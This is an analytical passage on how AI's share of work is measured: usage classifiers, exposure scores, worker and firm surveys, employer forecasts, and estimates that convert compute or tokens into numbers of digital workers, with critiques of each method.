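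Some of the movement came from the classifier. Anthropic had used a newer Claude model to label the August conversations, and when it relabelled them with the previous model, automation was 45% instead of 49%. The researchers still found a significant rise in the number of people handing over whole tasks. But changing the classifier moved the result by 4 percentage points. Automation fell by the same amount between August and November, when Anthropic changed models again, and rose by the same amount over the whole period. The chat figures are therefore weak evidence of any trend.

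The difference between chat and business traffic is much larger. Businesses and developers connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API). This suits work that runs without anyone typing, such as sorting emails or processing invoices, so a high automation share is plausible. But each API record contains only one request and response, with no link to earlier ones, so a long exchange could appear as several separate tasks handed over without discussion.

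Anthropic (2026) reported in March that, in data from February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly in chat and automation had fallen sharply in API traffic. By then Claude Code, the company's programming agent, made up a large share of API traffic. It splits a programming job into many small requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. At least part of the fall may therefore reflect a change in the sample rather than businesses taking work back from AI.

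### Tasks that people bring to Claude

In the first report, 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. A year later the figure was 49%. A task counts as covered if it appears in just 15 of every million conversations, so this doesn't mean that AI does a quarter of the work in half of all jobs. Physical therapists reached a quarter because people used Claude for tasks like research and patient education, but Claude gave no hands-on treatment. The measure also gives every occupation equal weight, whether it has a thousand workers or a million.

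The figure rose from 36% to 49% partly because Anthropic collected more data. The 36% comes from a single week, while the 49% combines the samples from all the reports up to January 2026. Once a task appears in a sample, it stays on the list, so the combined figure can rise but not fall. More samples would have picked up more rare tasks even if people's habits had stayed the same. The figure barely changed when Anthropic added the February 2026 data.

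Far fewer occupations had AI use in a large share of their tasks. In the first report, 11% had it in at least half, and only 4% had it in at least three-quarters.

### What happens when failures count

A task can appear in the records even if Claude does it badly. Appel and colleagues therefore introduced "effective AI coverage", the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully. They multiply each task's share of working time by Claude's success rate on it, then add up the results.

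A hypothetical clerk has nine tasks, two of which appear in the records. One takes 60% of her day, and Claude succeeds at it 80% of the time. The other takes 5% of her day, and Claude succeeds at it 60% of the time. Her task coverage is two-ninths, or 22%, but her effective coverage is 51% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6).

Real data entry workers show the same pattern. Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, but one of these, reading and entering data, takes up most of their time, so they have one of the highest scores of any occupation. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but they score lower than that share would suggest because it doesn't cover the laboratory work that takes the most time.

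Weighting tasks by time makes the success rates look more reliable than they are. Claude judges from the transcript whether it completed the task, which gives success rates of 67% in chat and 49% in API traffic, but a transcript doesn't show whether a client later found a mistake. If users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, the rates will be too high for work in general. Effective coverage is also closer to a measure of exposure than of adoption. Radiologists score highly because Claude does well at interpreting images and writing reports, but this doesn't show that radiologists use Claude for either.

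Appel and colleagues also used the success rates to revise an estimate of how much AI could raise American productivity. Claude had estimated how long each task would take a person with and without AI. The researchers converted the time savings to logarithms, weighted them by each task's share of wages and added them up. The total implied that widespread use of AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for a decade.

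That estimate assumed that AI always succeeded. The researchers revised it by multiplying each task's gain by Claude's success rate, so a task at which Claude succeeds two-thirds of the time contributes two-thirds as much. At the average chat success rate of 67%, 1.8 points becomes 1.2. With API data, the result was 1.0, slightly more than the average success rate of 49% would give, presumably because Claude succeeded more often at the tasks that contributed most to the total.

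The revision may still be too generous, because it treats a failed attempt as saving no time, when it can actually waste time.

Other assumptions matter even more than reliability. The 1.8-point estimate includes only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would raise it to about 5 points. If the tasks within a job depend on one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Also counting failures lowers it to 0.8 for chat and 0.6 for API traffic. The calculation shows how much reliability matters, but its range is too wide for a forecast. It also relies on data from models released before November 2025, and current models are far more capable.

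### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined these records with the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to measure how much of AI's potential people were using. Their study, *Labor market impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, calls the result "observed exposure". A task counts if the ratings mark it as exposed and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks get full weight if that use is automated and half weight if it is augmentative. The researchers then average the tasks in each occupation, weighting each task by the time it takes.

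Yanatma (2026), in *How AI will reshape work*, an article for Euronews, lists the results by occupational group.

| Occupational group | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematical | 94.3% | 35.8% |
| Business and finance | 94.3% | 28.4% |
| Office and administrative | 90% | 34.3% |
| Legal | 89% | 20.4% |
| Sales | 62% | 26.9% |

Massenkoff and McCrory's own text gives 33% instead of 35.8% for computing and mathematical occupations. Either figure is far below theoretical exposure. For example, a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but the researchers never saw Claude do this. They suggest that legal limits, the need for special software and the need for a person to check the results all slow adoption.

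Part of the gap, however, comes from the measure's design. Augmentation, in which people work through a task with the AI, gets half weight, so observed exposure would be only 47% if people used Claude this way for every theoretically exposed computing task. The measure also leaves out use of other companies' AI. In Anthropic's later survey, users said that AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests.

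In another respect, observed exposure makes AI use look more widespread than it is. Once enough people have used Claude for a task, the task counts toward the whole occupation's score, even though some workers have never used Claude for it. Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, but that doesn't mean Claude does three-quarters of their work. Occupations with a score of zero, such as cooks and bartenders, employ 30% of American workers.

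The usage records seem to add information to the older ratings. For every 10 points of observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of an occupation's employment growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. Theoretical exposure alone has no such relationship with the forecasts. But these are only forecasts, and Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They did find that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant.

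### Google's ATLAS

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, July 2026) analysed nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April with Google's Gemini app, its AI search mode and the free tier of its API. The researchers' software removed personal details, separated work from other uses, summarised each interaction and discarded the full text. It then grouped similar summaries and matched each group, rather than each conversation, to an O\*NET task. It dropped any group with fewer than 10 users.

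Google found some AI use in 68% of occupations, which together employ 88% of American workers. In the median occupation with any use, people used AI for 21% of the tasks. Only 3% of occupations had AI use in more than three-quarters of their tasks. Anthropic found AI use in at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, so its median must be just below a quarter, which is close to Google's. The two companies have different users and sort conversations differently, so the agreement makes it more believable that people use AI in many occupations, but usually for a small share of the tasks.

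The companies differ much more on automation. At Google, almost 65% of work-related conversations were about non-routine cognitive work, such as design or testing a hypothesis. In fewer than 10% of those, people tried to have AI do a whole task. In most of the others, they asked for ideas, information, comments or a partial draft.

A stricter definition probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's 45%. Google's sample also has no content from its paid API, which businesses use, or from its programming agent, and automation is most likely in those products. In Anthropic's records from November, about three-quarters of API traffic was automation. Iscenko and colleagues say they found no evidence that AI is about to displace office workers on a massive scale, but their sample could easily have excluded such evidence.

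Google's study has more information on work that Anthropic's records barely cover. Car mechanics and industrial mechanics, for example, used AI to interpret test results and trace electrical faults, often with photographs or videos. Only 14% of conversations outside the API were about paid work. Much of the rest was about household management, shopping and government paperwork, which count only if the total includes unpaid work. Iscenko and colleagues calculate that if AI saved Americans an average of half an hour a week on such activities, the time would be worth about $100 billion.

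### Conversations and the economy's work

None of these percentages is a share of the economy's work. Suppose an office does 1,000 tasks a week and uses Claude for 20 of them. Claude does nine alone and works with staff on the other 11. Anthropic's records cover only those 20 tasks, so the office's automation share is 45%, even though Claude does less than 1% of the office's tasks alone.

The mix of tasks in AI conversations differs greatly from the mix of tasks people do at work. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude chats in February 2026, but computing and mathematical occupations employ only about 4% of American workers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports a similar gap among researchers, with data analysis accounting for 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their working time.

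Each company also sees only its own users. If programmers left Claude for a competitor, Anthropic would record less programming even if they were using AI more than before. Similarly, as programmers moved from chat to Claude Code between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks fell by 18% in Anthropic's chat traffic and rose by 14% in its API traffic. Usage also varies by season. Coursework fell from 19% of chats in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

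The classifiers have no information about the user's occupation. A question about nutrition can count as a dietitian's task even if it comes from someone planning dinner. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations that passed their first screening had nothing to do with the user's work. Anthropic has since separated work from personal use and coursework, though it still has to infer the category from the text. In November 2025, work made up 46% of chats.

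Counting conversations also gives a quick question the same weight as hours of work by an agent. This mattered less in 2024, and Handa and colleagues found almost the same pattern across occupations when they counted user accounts instead. Since then, people have begun to use AI in very different ways. According to Anthropic's June report, the median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. For usage inside Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues instead measured agents' running time, which distinguishes long sessions from short ones.

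The records also stop when the user closes the conversation. A manager may ask for a report in one message and then spend the afternoon rewriting it, or throw it away. Claude would label either case automation, because the records don't show what she did with the report.

Finally, the companies that publish these studies sell the AI they study, so they have an interest in showing that it is useful, and perhaps in reassuring people that it won't take their jobs. Anthropic publishes its totals for each task, so outsiders can repeat many of its calculations, while Google limits access to its final data to a small team. In both cases, privacy rules prevent outsiders from reading the conversations to check the labels.

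## What do workers and firms say AI does?

AI companies' records don't cover people who never use AI, and they rarely show a user's occupation. Researchers can fill both gaps by asking workers and managers. In May 2026, 45% of American workers said they used generative AI (AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts) for their jobs. But AI's share of the work is much smaller, probably a few per cent of working hours.

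### Asking workers about ten tasks

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. They surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers aged 18 to 64 online, in August and November 2025 and in February and May 2026. O\*NET lists about 2,000 "detailed work activities", which are shorter and plainer than its task statements but still far too many for a survey. So the researchers asked each worker's occupation and showed them the ten most important activities for that occupation. Workers ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average. Those who used AI at work then ticked the ones it regularly helped them with.

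Bick and colleagues call AI adoption "widespread but shallow." A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it. Two in five tasks had a rate above 20%, but fewer than 3% of tasks had a rate above 50%. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or to collect biological specimens from patients.

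Rates for whole occupations were much higher. About 87% of computer and information research scientists and 80% of chief executives used AI. Occupation rates can be higher because a worker counts as a user if AI helps with any part of the job. If an occupation had five tasks, and each worker had an independent 30% chance of using AI for each task, 83% of workers would use it for at least one. In reality the chances aren't independent, because some people use AI for nearly everything and others for nothing.

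The survey's figures could be too high, because its respondents had signed up to answer online surveys for money and may be more comfortable with AI than other people in the same jobs. The researchers weighted the answers to match the workforce by age, education, occupation and other characteristics, but that can't fully correct for such a difference. The figures could also be too low, because people may not notice AI built into other software, such as automatic writing suggestions. Bick and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound for this second reason.

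### How well exposure predicts use

The researchers used these data to check exposure scores against actual use. They report that the scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Their charts also include a 2018 score for machine learning that explains only 0.6%.

Eloundou and colleagues' ratings explain 5% of the variation if only directly exposed tasks count, and 50% if tasks that need extra software also count in full. People and GPT-4 had agreed least on the ratings of direct exposure.

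Clerical workers used AI much less than expected from their exposure scores. Only 8% of receptionists used it, compared with an expected 54%, and 17% of medical secretaries did, compared with an expected 61%. Privacy rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills may explain the difference, but the survey didn't test these explanations directly.

Some of the results that exceeded predictions are hard to believe. About 61% of construction equipment operators said they used AI at work, three times the predicted share. The researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and an estimate from so few people can easily be off by ten percentage points or more. With hundreds of occupations to compare, those with the largest gaps between reported and predicted use also tend to have the largest errors.

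The task itself accounts for only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, so even a perfect score for each task would leave most of the variation between individuals unexplained. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, but allowing for each person's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44%. Part of the increase to 44% may come from how people fill in surveys, since someone who ticks boxes freely will appear to use AI for more tasks than they do.

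Bick and colleagues think that learning is an important reason for the differences. Among people who used AI for at least one task, those who had started at least six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. But early users may have been keener from the start. To reduce this problem, the researchers calculated how much each worker would use AI for their other tasks based on average use among people doing those tasks. They used this figure to estimate how much using AI for some tasks encourages people to use it for others. A 10-point increase in the share of other tasks done with AI raised the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 points.

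This result assumes that keen AI users don't have more tasks suited to AI than colleagues in similar occupations. That is doubtful, because a nurse who likes computers, for example, may volunteer for the paperwork. The researchers couldn't test the result reliably within narrow occupations, where people's tasks are too similar. If learning matters as much as they think, adoption could keep rising even without better AI models.

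### Why surveys and company records disagree

The researchers also compared their survey with published data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They sorted AI use in each source into the same 332 kinds of activity and calculated the correlation between the shares. A correlation of 1 would mean the shares rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Compared with | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic |
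|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.11 | | |
| Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.38 | |
| Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

All six correlations are below 0.4, so the companies' records disagree with one another as well as with the survey.

A few very large categories account for most of the disagreement. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages fall under editing written materials, while O\*NET lists that activity only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Far more people edit than that, but O\*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger activity, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document.

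O\*NET's activities describe both what someone does and why, and a classifier often can't infer the purpose from the conversation alone. Suppose an economics professor asks AI to analyse data for a paper. In O\*NET's terms, she is researching a topic in her area of expertise. Without information about her occupation, a classifier may assign the conversation to "analyze data to identify trends", which isn't on the list for economics professors. General descriptions like this one therefore collect conversations from many occupations. The ten largest activities make up 46% to 61% of use in the companies' records, compared with 22% in the survey.

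Anthropic found a similar mismatch in its survey of Claude users. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers presumably use Claude mostly for tasks that aren't specific to management.

This problem makes it risky to use conversations with AI to infer which occupations use it. For example, if marketing staff ask AI for a lot of editing, editors will look more exposed than they are. Massenkoff and McCrory's "observed exposure" relies on such conversations, and Bick and colleagues expect such measures to be inaccurate.

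Classification is only one cause. When the researchers merged the 332 activities into nine broad ones, the survey's correlation with OpenAI's data rose to 0.58, but its correlation with Microsoft's was still only 0.20. The companies also have different users and count use differently. OpenAI counts single messages, while Anthropic and Microsoft count whole conversations. The number of chats about a task equals the amount of that work in the economy times its AI adoption rate times the number of chats each use requires. If ten people each need one message to draft a letter and one person needs 20 to fix a program, two-thirds of the messages are about programming.

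The survey is also an imperfect standard. Editing makes up only 0.1% of AI use in it, because most people who edit with AI never saw editing among their ten activities. The survey is better evidence than the records of who uses AI, but weaker evidence of what people ask AI to do.

### What firms report

Firms report less use of AI than workers do. The US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 117,000 firms replied. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms had used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms were more likely to use AI. Only about 10% of the firms contacted replied, so these figures could be too high or too low if firms that use AI were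 more or less willing to reply than other firms.

The weighted figure means that about 32% of employees work for a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. Yet 41% of the labour force used generative AI in November 2025, according to data from Bick and colleagues reported by the Federal Reserve (2026). If both figures are right, some people must use AI at work without their firm reporting it. Bonney and colleagues did find firms where workers used AI for their tasks although the firm hadn't adopted it for any business function. The surveys also cover different people, since the Census Bureau leaves out government, farms and businesses without employees. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, also weighted by employment, 78% reported that their firms used AI.

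The Census Bureau also asked firms how AI had affected workers' tasks over the previous six months. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* explains that the most quoted result covers only firms that reported some effect. Of these firms, 66% said AI had only augmented tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced a small number. These answers show how common replacement is among firms, but not how much work AI took over.

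About 5% of the firms using AI said it had changed their number of employees, with increases about as common as decreases. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues also found about 5% in an earlier Census survey, when firms expected that share to reach almost 12% soon. Firms have also overestimated adoption. In the winter of 2025–26, they expected 22% of firms to be using AI within six months, but the share stayed between 17% and 20% until May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

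### Employers' guesses about machines' share

For a 2018 report, the World Economic Forum asked executives at more than 300 large companies, which together had 15 million employees, how much work machines do. According to the Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), the executives estimated that machines performed 29% of task hours and would perform 42% by 2022. The forecast for 2025 was 52%, according to the Star Tribune's *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025* (2018).

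By the 2025 edition, the Forum was asking about the share of tasks rather than hours, and had added a category for tasks that people and technology do together. *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights* gives the new figures.

| Year and type of figure | People | Combination | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, estimate (hours) | 71% | not used | 29% |
| 2022, forecast made in 2018 (hours) | 58% | not used | 42% |
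| 2025, forecast made in 2018 (hours) | 48% | not used | 52% |
| 2025, estimate (tasks) | 47% | 30% | 22% |
| 2030, forecast made in 2025 (tasks) | 33% | 33% | 34% |

The forecast of 52% was correct only if every combined task counts entirely as machine work, since the machine-only share is 22% and the combined share is 30%. Counting half of the combined tasks as machine work gives 37%. Counting none gives 22%, which is lower than the estimate for 2018. Counting half seems the most reasonable of the three, so the forecast was probably much too high.

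Converting tasks to hours could change this result, because some tasks take much longer than others. The Forum also published the 2025 edition in the first week of January, so employers must have answered before the forecast year began. But a year's difference is unlikely to close a 15-point gap.

A more basic problem is that both editions rely on guesses. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) covers more than 1,000 employers with over 14 million workers, but a large sample doesn't help much if the people answering don't know. Few companies record how many hours of each task their machines perform, and two executives could easily disagree about whether a spreadsheet does part of an accountant's work. The new forecast that technology will mainly perform 34% of tasks by 2030 is also a guess, and it could be too low because employers made it before the large improvements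 in AI of 2025 and 2026.

### Handing over whole tasks

Workers can at least describe what has happened to their own tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) is based on a July survey of about 1,100 employed adults. The sample is smaller than Bick and colleagues' but probably more representative, because the polling company Ipsos (2026) drew it from a panel that it recruits by random sampling. Epoch AI asked about ten common office and technical tasks. One question was whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task that the worker or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor.

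One in five workers said this had happened with at least one of the tasks. The most common of these tasks was analysing data, which 7% of workers named. This is better evidence of substitution than ordinary adoption figures, because it refers to work that another person used to do. But the share of work that AI took over could be much smaller than a fifth. If each of those workers had handed over a tenth of their work, AI would have taken over 2% of the total. Because the question included the worker's team, several colleagues could also have reported the same change.

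AI usually did only part of a task. Among people who designed software or computer systems, 57% used AI to do so, but only 10% had it do most or all of the work. For each of the other nine tasks, the share who had AI do most or all of the work was below 7%.

Workers used 66% of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits. This could mean that the output was good, or that nobody checked it carefully. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

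Anthropic surveyed users of its own product, Claude, from April 2026 and linked about 9,700 of them to records of their sessions. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People who handed over more whole tasks to Claude thought AI could do a larger share of their work. They may have learned what Claude can do by delegating to it, or delegated because they already trusted it.

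These users are very different from the workforce. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions during the weeks it studied. The results are useful for comparing different kinds of Claude users, such as beginners and experienced professionals, but not for measuring how much of the economy's work AI does.

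### From users to hours saved

Adoption rates overstate AI's share of the work because they count a person who uses AI to write one email a month the same as a programmer who uses it all day. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), only three in ten workers used AI at least weekly.

A better measure would start with what people do with their time. Bick and colleagues use much the same rule as Arnon did to estimate AI's effect on productivity, but apply it to each task and add up the results:

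Gain in output = sum of (task's share of all work × adoption rate × productivity gain for those who use AI)

The survey gives good estimates of adoption and rough ones of each task's share, but the researchers didn't estimate the gain for each task in this study.

We can still work out a rough total for 100 workers who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. At the May 2026 rate, 45 of them use AI. Users' average time with AI has stayed about the same since late 2024, so suppose for illustration that each spends five hours a week on work in which they use it. Suppose also that AI cuts the time this work takes by 25%, the average saving Arnon took from studies of AI tools. Together, the 45 workers would then spend 225 hours a week on work that would have taken 300 hours without AI.

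| Measure | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Tasks for which workers use AI | about 1 in 5 | 20% |
| Hours spent using AI | 225 of 4,000 | 5.6% |
| Hours saved | 75, compared with 4,000 worked | 1.9% |

The second row is an approximate average of the adoption rates in Bick and colleagues' survey, weighting each task by the number of people who do it. It is less than half the first row because most users use AI for only some of their tasks. The last two rows assume that users spend five hours a week with AI, and would double if they spent ten.

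The estimate depends just as much on the assumed time saving. In Epoch AI's survey, when AI did part of the work, only 37% of tasks took less time and about one in six took longer. Suppose the faster tasks take 25% less time, the slower ones take 25% more, and the rest don't change. The 45 users then save only about 12 hours in all, or 0.3% of the total. When AI did most or all of the work, 53% of tasks took less time, and using that share would raise the saving to about 22 hours.

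Hours saved can also understate how much AI does. In Anthropic's survey, 82% of users said AI had increased the scope of their work. A manager who asks for a market analysis she would never have had time to write saves no time, even if AI does nearly all the work. And if she leaves an agent to write it overnight, those hours don't count as time she spent using AI.

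## Can computing power be converted into a number of workers?

Surveys miss much of the work that AI agents do while nobody is watching. A count based on computing power could include it, because chips run day and night. Researchers have therefore tried to convert AI companies' chips into digital-worker equivalents, the number of human workers whose output the chips could match on tasks AI can do. The result depends mostly on how much computing they treat as equal to a day of human work. For OpenAI in 2025, estimates range from 400,000 to about 300 million workers.

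### From tokens to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first started from OpenAI's hardware, which was equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. OpenAI used about 44% of this capacity, equivalent to 480,000 H100s, to run finished models, and the rest to train new ones and run experiments. Chips running a language model rarely get close to their top speed, so Epoch AI assumed they reached 5% to 30% of it, which gives about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed perhaps 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

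The other calculation started from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added 25% for API traffic, which brought the total to 20 trillion. Combining both calculations gave a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours, that comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

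This treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought, which may be badly wrong. Epoch AI therefore also used tests by METR, which compares the tasks AI models can complete with the time those tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour workday would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

| Tokens treated as a day's work | Digital workers at OpenAI |
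|---|---|
| 240,000 (human thought) | 80 million |
| 800,000 (software tasks, low estimate) | 24 million |
| 8 million (software tasks, high estimate) | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's combined median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom.

The software figures are better evidence because they are based on completed tasks rather than thinking speed. But they may not apply to other work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, as estimated from thinking speed. The method also counts eight separate one-hour tasks as a day's work, but a project that takes a person all day may be much harder for AI than eight short tasks.

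Buckminster Fuller's count of "energy slaves" had a similar weakness, since it depended on how much work he assumed a labourer could do in a day.

### Comparing chips with brains

An older method compares chips directly with brains, without counting tokens. It assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or 8.6 × 10^19 in 24 hours. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would then equal those of about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

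Epoch AI describes the brain-based estimate of 100,000 workers as around 500 times smaller than its own token-based estimate of 7 million, but it is only 70 times smaller. Even 70 is too high, because the two methods assume different working days. The token method compares chips that run all day with a person who works for eight hours, while the brain method counts the brain's operations day and night. If the brain method counted only eight hours of brain activity, OpenAI's chips would equal about 350,000 workers, and the ratio would fall to 20.

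Much of the remaining gap arises because the methods assign different amounts of computing to a thought. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second and gets through 240,000 tokens in eight hours uses about 120 trillion operations per token, while GPT-5 used at most 600 billion. A token of human thought may contain far more than one of GPT-5's, or the figure for the brain may be much too high. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is hard to determine how many operations a brain performs.

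A more basic flaw in the brain method is that its estimate doesn't depend on what the chips are running. The estimate would be 350,000 workers whether the chips ran GPT-5 or a model that could barely write a sentence.

### Counting agents

A year later, Epoch AI based its estimate on the supply of memory chips. Makers of AI chips can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model while it runs, so its supply limits how many AI chips they can make. Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) takes projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculates how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips they could supply, and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip could run at once. It counts each nonstop session of a model such as the one in Claude Code as one agent.

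Epoch AI used this method to estimate that the chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee works. Li and Bye equate the agents with 140 million to 700 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model, they could support about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

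The 2025 figure of 7 million and the 2026 figure of at least 140 million measure different things, so they don't show that the digital workforce grew twentyfold in a year. The 2025 figure covers one company's chips and includes an attempt to account for how much work they could complete. The 2026 figure covers the whole world, includes chips not yet made, and counts only hours.

Counting tokens gives a rough check on the hours. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the slowest speed that users would accept at 35 tokens a second. An agent running nonstop at that speed writes about 3 million tokens a day. If it needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did for software tasks, it does the work of 0.4 to 3.8 people, so counting it as 4.2 workers is generous. But newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task or write faster.

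### More workers or more tasks

GATE, an economic model developed at Epoch AI, distinguishes between two effects of extra computing power. Companies can use it to run more copies of existing AI models, which adds digital workers for tasks that AI can already do, or to train better models, which adds to the tasks AI can do.

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and 100 people. AI can do five of the tasks, and 500 digital workers, each as productive as a person, divide those five equally among themselves. The 100 people divide up the other five. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks depend on one another.

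| Change | Effect on output |
|---|---|
| Double the digital workers to 1,000 | +9% |
| Add an unlimited number of digital workers | +20% |
| Keep 500, but let AI do a sixth task | +29% |

In this example, automating one more task is worth more than adding any number of extra workers, because the people who used to do that task can help with the four that still need people. The example assumes that they can change jobs easily.

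A count of digital workers is of little use without a list of the tasks they can do. Epoch AI warned that its estimate of 7 million digital workers for 2025 did not mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees, since most jobs include tasks that AI couldn't do no matter how much computing power it had.

### From capacity to work done

Even on tasks AI can do, these estimates describe what chips could do if used for work, and many of the chips won't be running at all. Epoch AI notes that shipment data don't show deployment, because chips can wait a long time to be installed, some are never used, and older ones lose their value. Li and Bye add that delays in building data centres could postpone deployment of the hardware in their estimate.

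Training takes another large share. If Epoch AI had counted all of OpenAI's chips, not just the 44% that ran finished models, its median would have been 16 million instead of 7 million. Li and Bye's range covers all the projected hardware, but when they estimate revenue, they assume that only 20% of the computing serves paying users. Twenty percent of their range is 28 million to 140 million workers.

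Those users would also have to want that much work. At current prices, the 20% would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading AI developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices could fall or demand could grow faster, but Li and Bye also think there could be more agents than people have work for.

Some of the work will also be unusable. If agents were busy half the available time and half of what they produced was good enough to use, the range of 28 million to 140 million would fall to 7 million to 35 million. These fractions are only illustrative, but they show how an estimate of hundreds of millions of workers can be consistent with much less work.

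The 19 trillion tokens also include many from ChatGPT messages that have nothing to do with anyone's job.

### What tokens measure

Companies could avoid some of these problems by counting the tokens their models actually process. But the number of tokens a chip can produce depends heavily on the length of the request, because the model has to retrieve stored information about all the text so far to generate each new token, and moving that information out of memory takes time.

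In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI calculated the capacity of all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, if they all ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long agent sessions. At 240,000 tokens per worker per working day, they would equal 7.2 billion workers with the shorter requests and 180 million with the longer ones.

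Counting arithmetic operations doesn't solve this, because memory often limits the chips. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Token totals also mix reading with writing, and agents read a great deal. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each of 50 steps, it rereads everything so far and writes 1,000 tokens. By the end it has written 50,000 tokens and read 1.7 million. If it took 100 steps, it would write twice as much but read more than three times as much.

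On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion, according to Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Most of the agents' tokens came from rereading text they had already seen, so the fivefold difference is poor evidence that agents did five times as much work as people.

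Estimates based on tokens depend heavily on whether they count all tokens or only those the models write. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 23.5 million each per day. If the models read 25 tokens for every one they wrote, as Epoch AI assumes, they wrote about 0.9 million per employee per day.

| Tokens counted | Tokens treated as a day's work | Digital workers per Meta employee |
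|---|---|---|
| Read and written | 240,000 | 98 |
| Written only | 240,000 | 4 |
| Written only | 800,000 | 1.1 |
| Written only | 8 million | 0.1 |

Meta would have more than 8 million digital workers according to the first row and fewer than 10,000 according to the last. The bottom two rows are more sensible because they use the number of tokens a model needed to complete a task, but their results still differ by a factor of ten.

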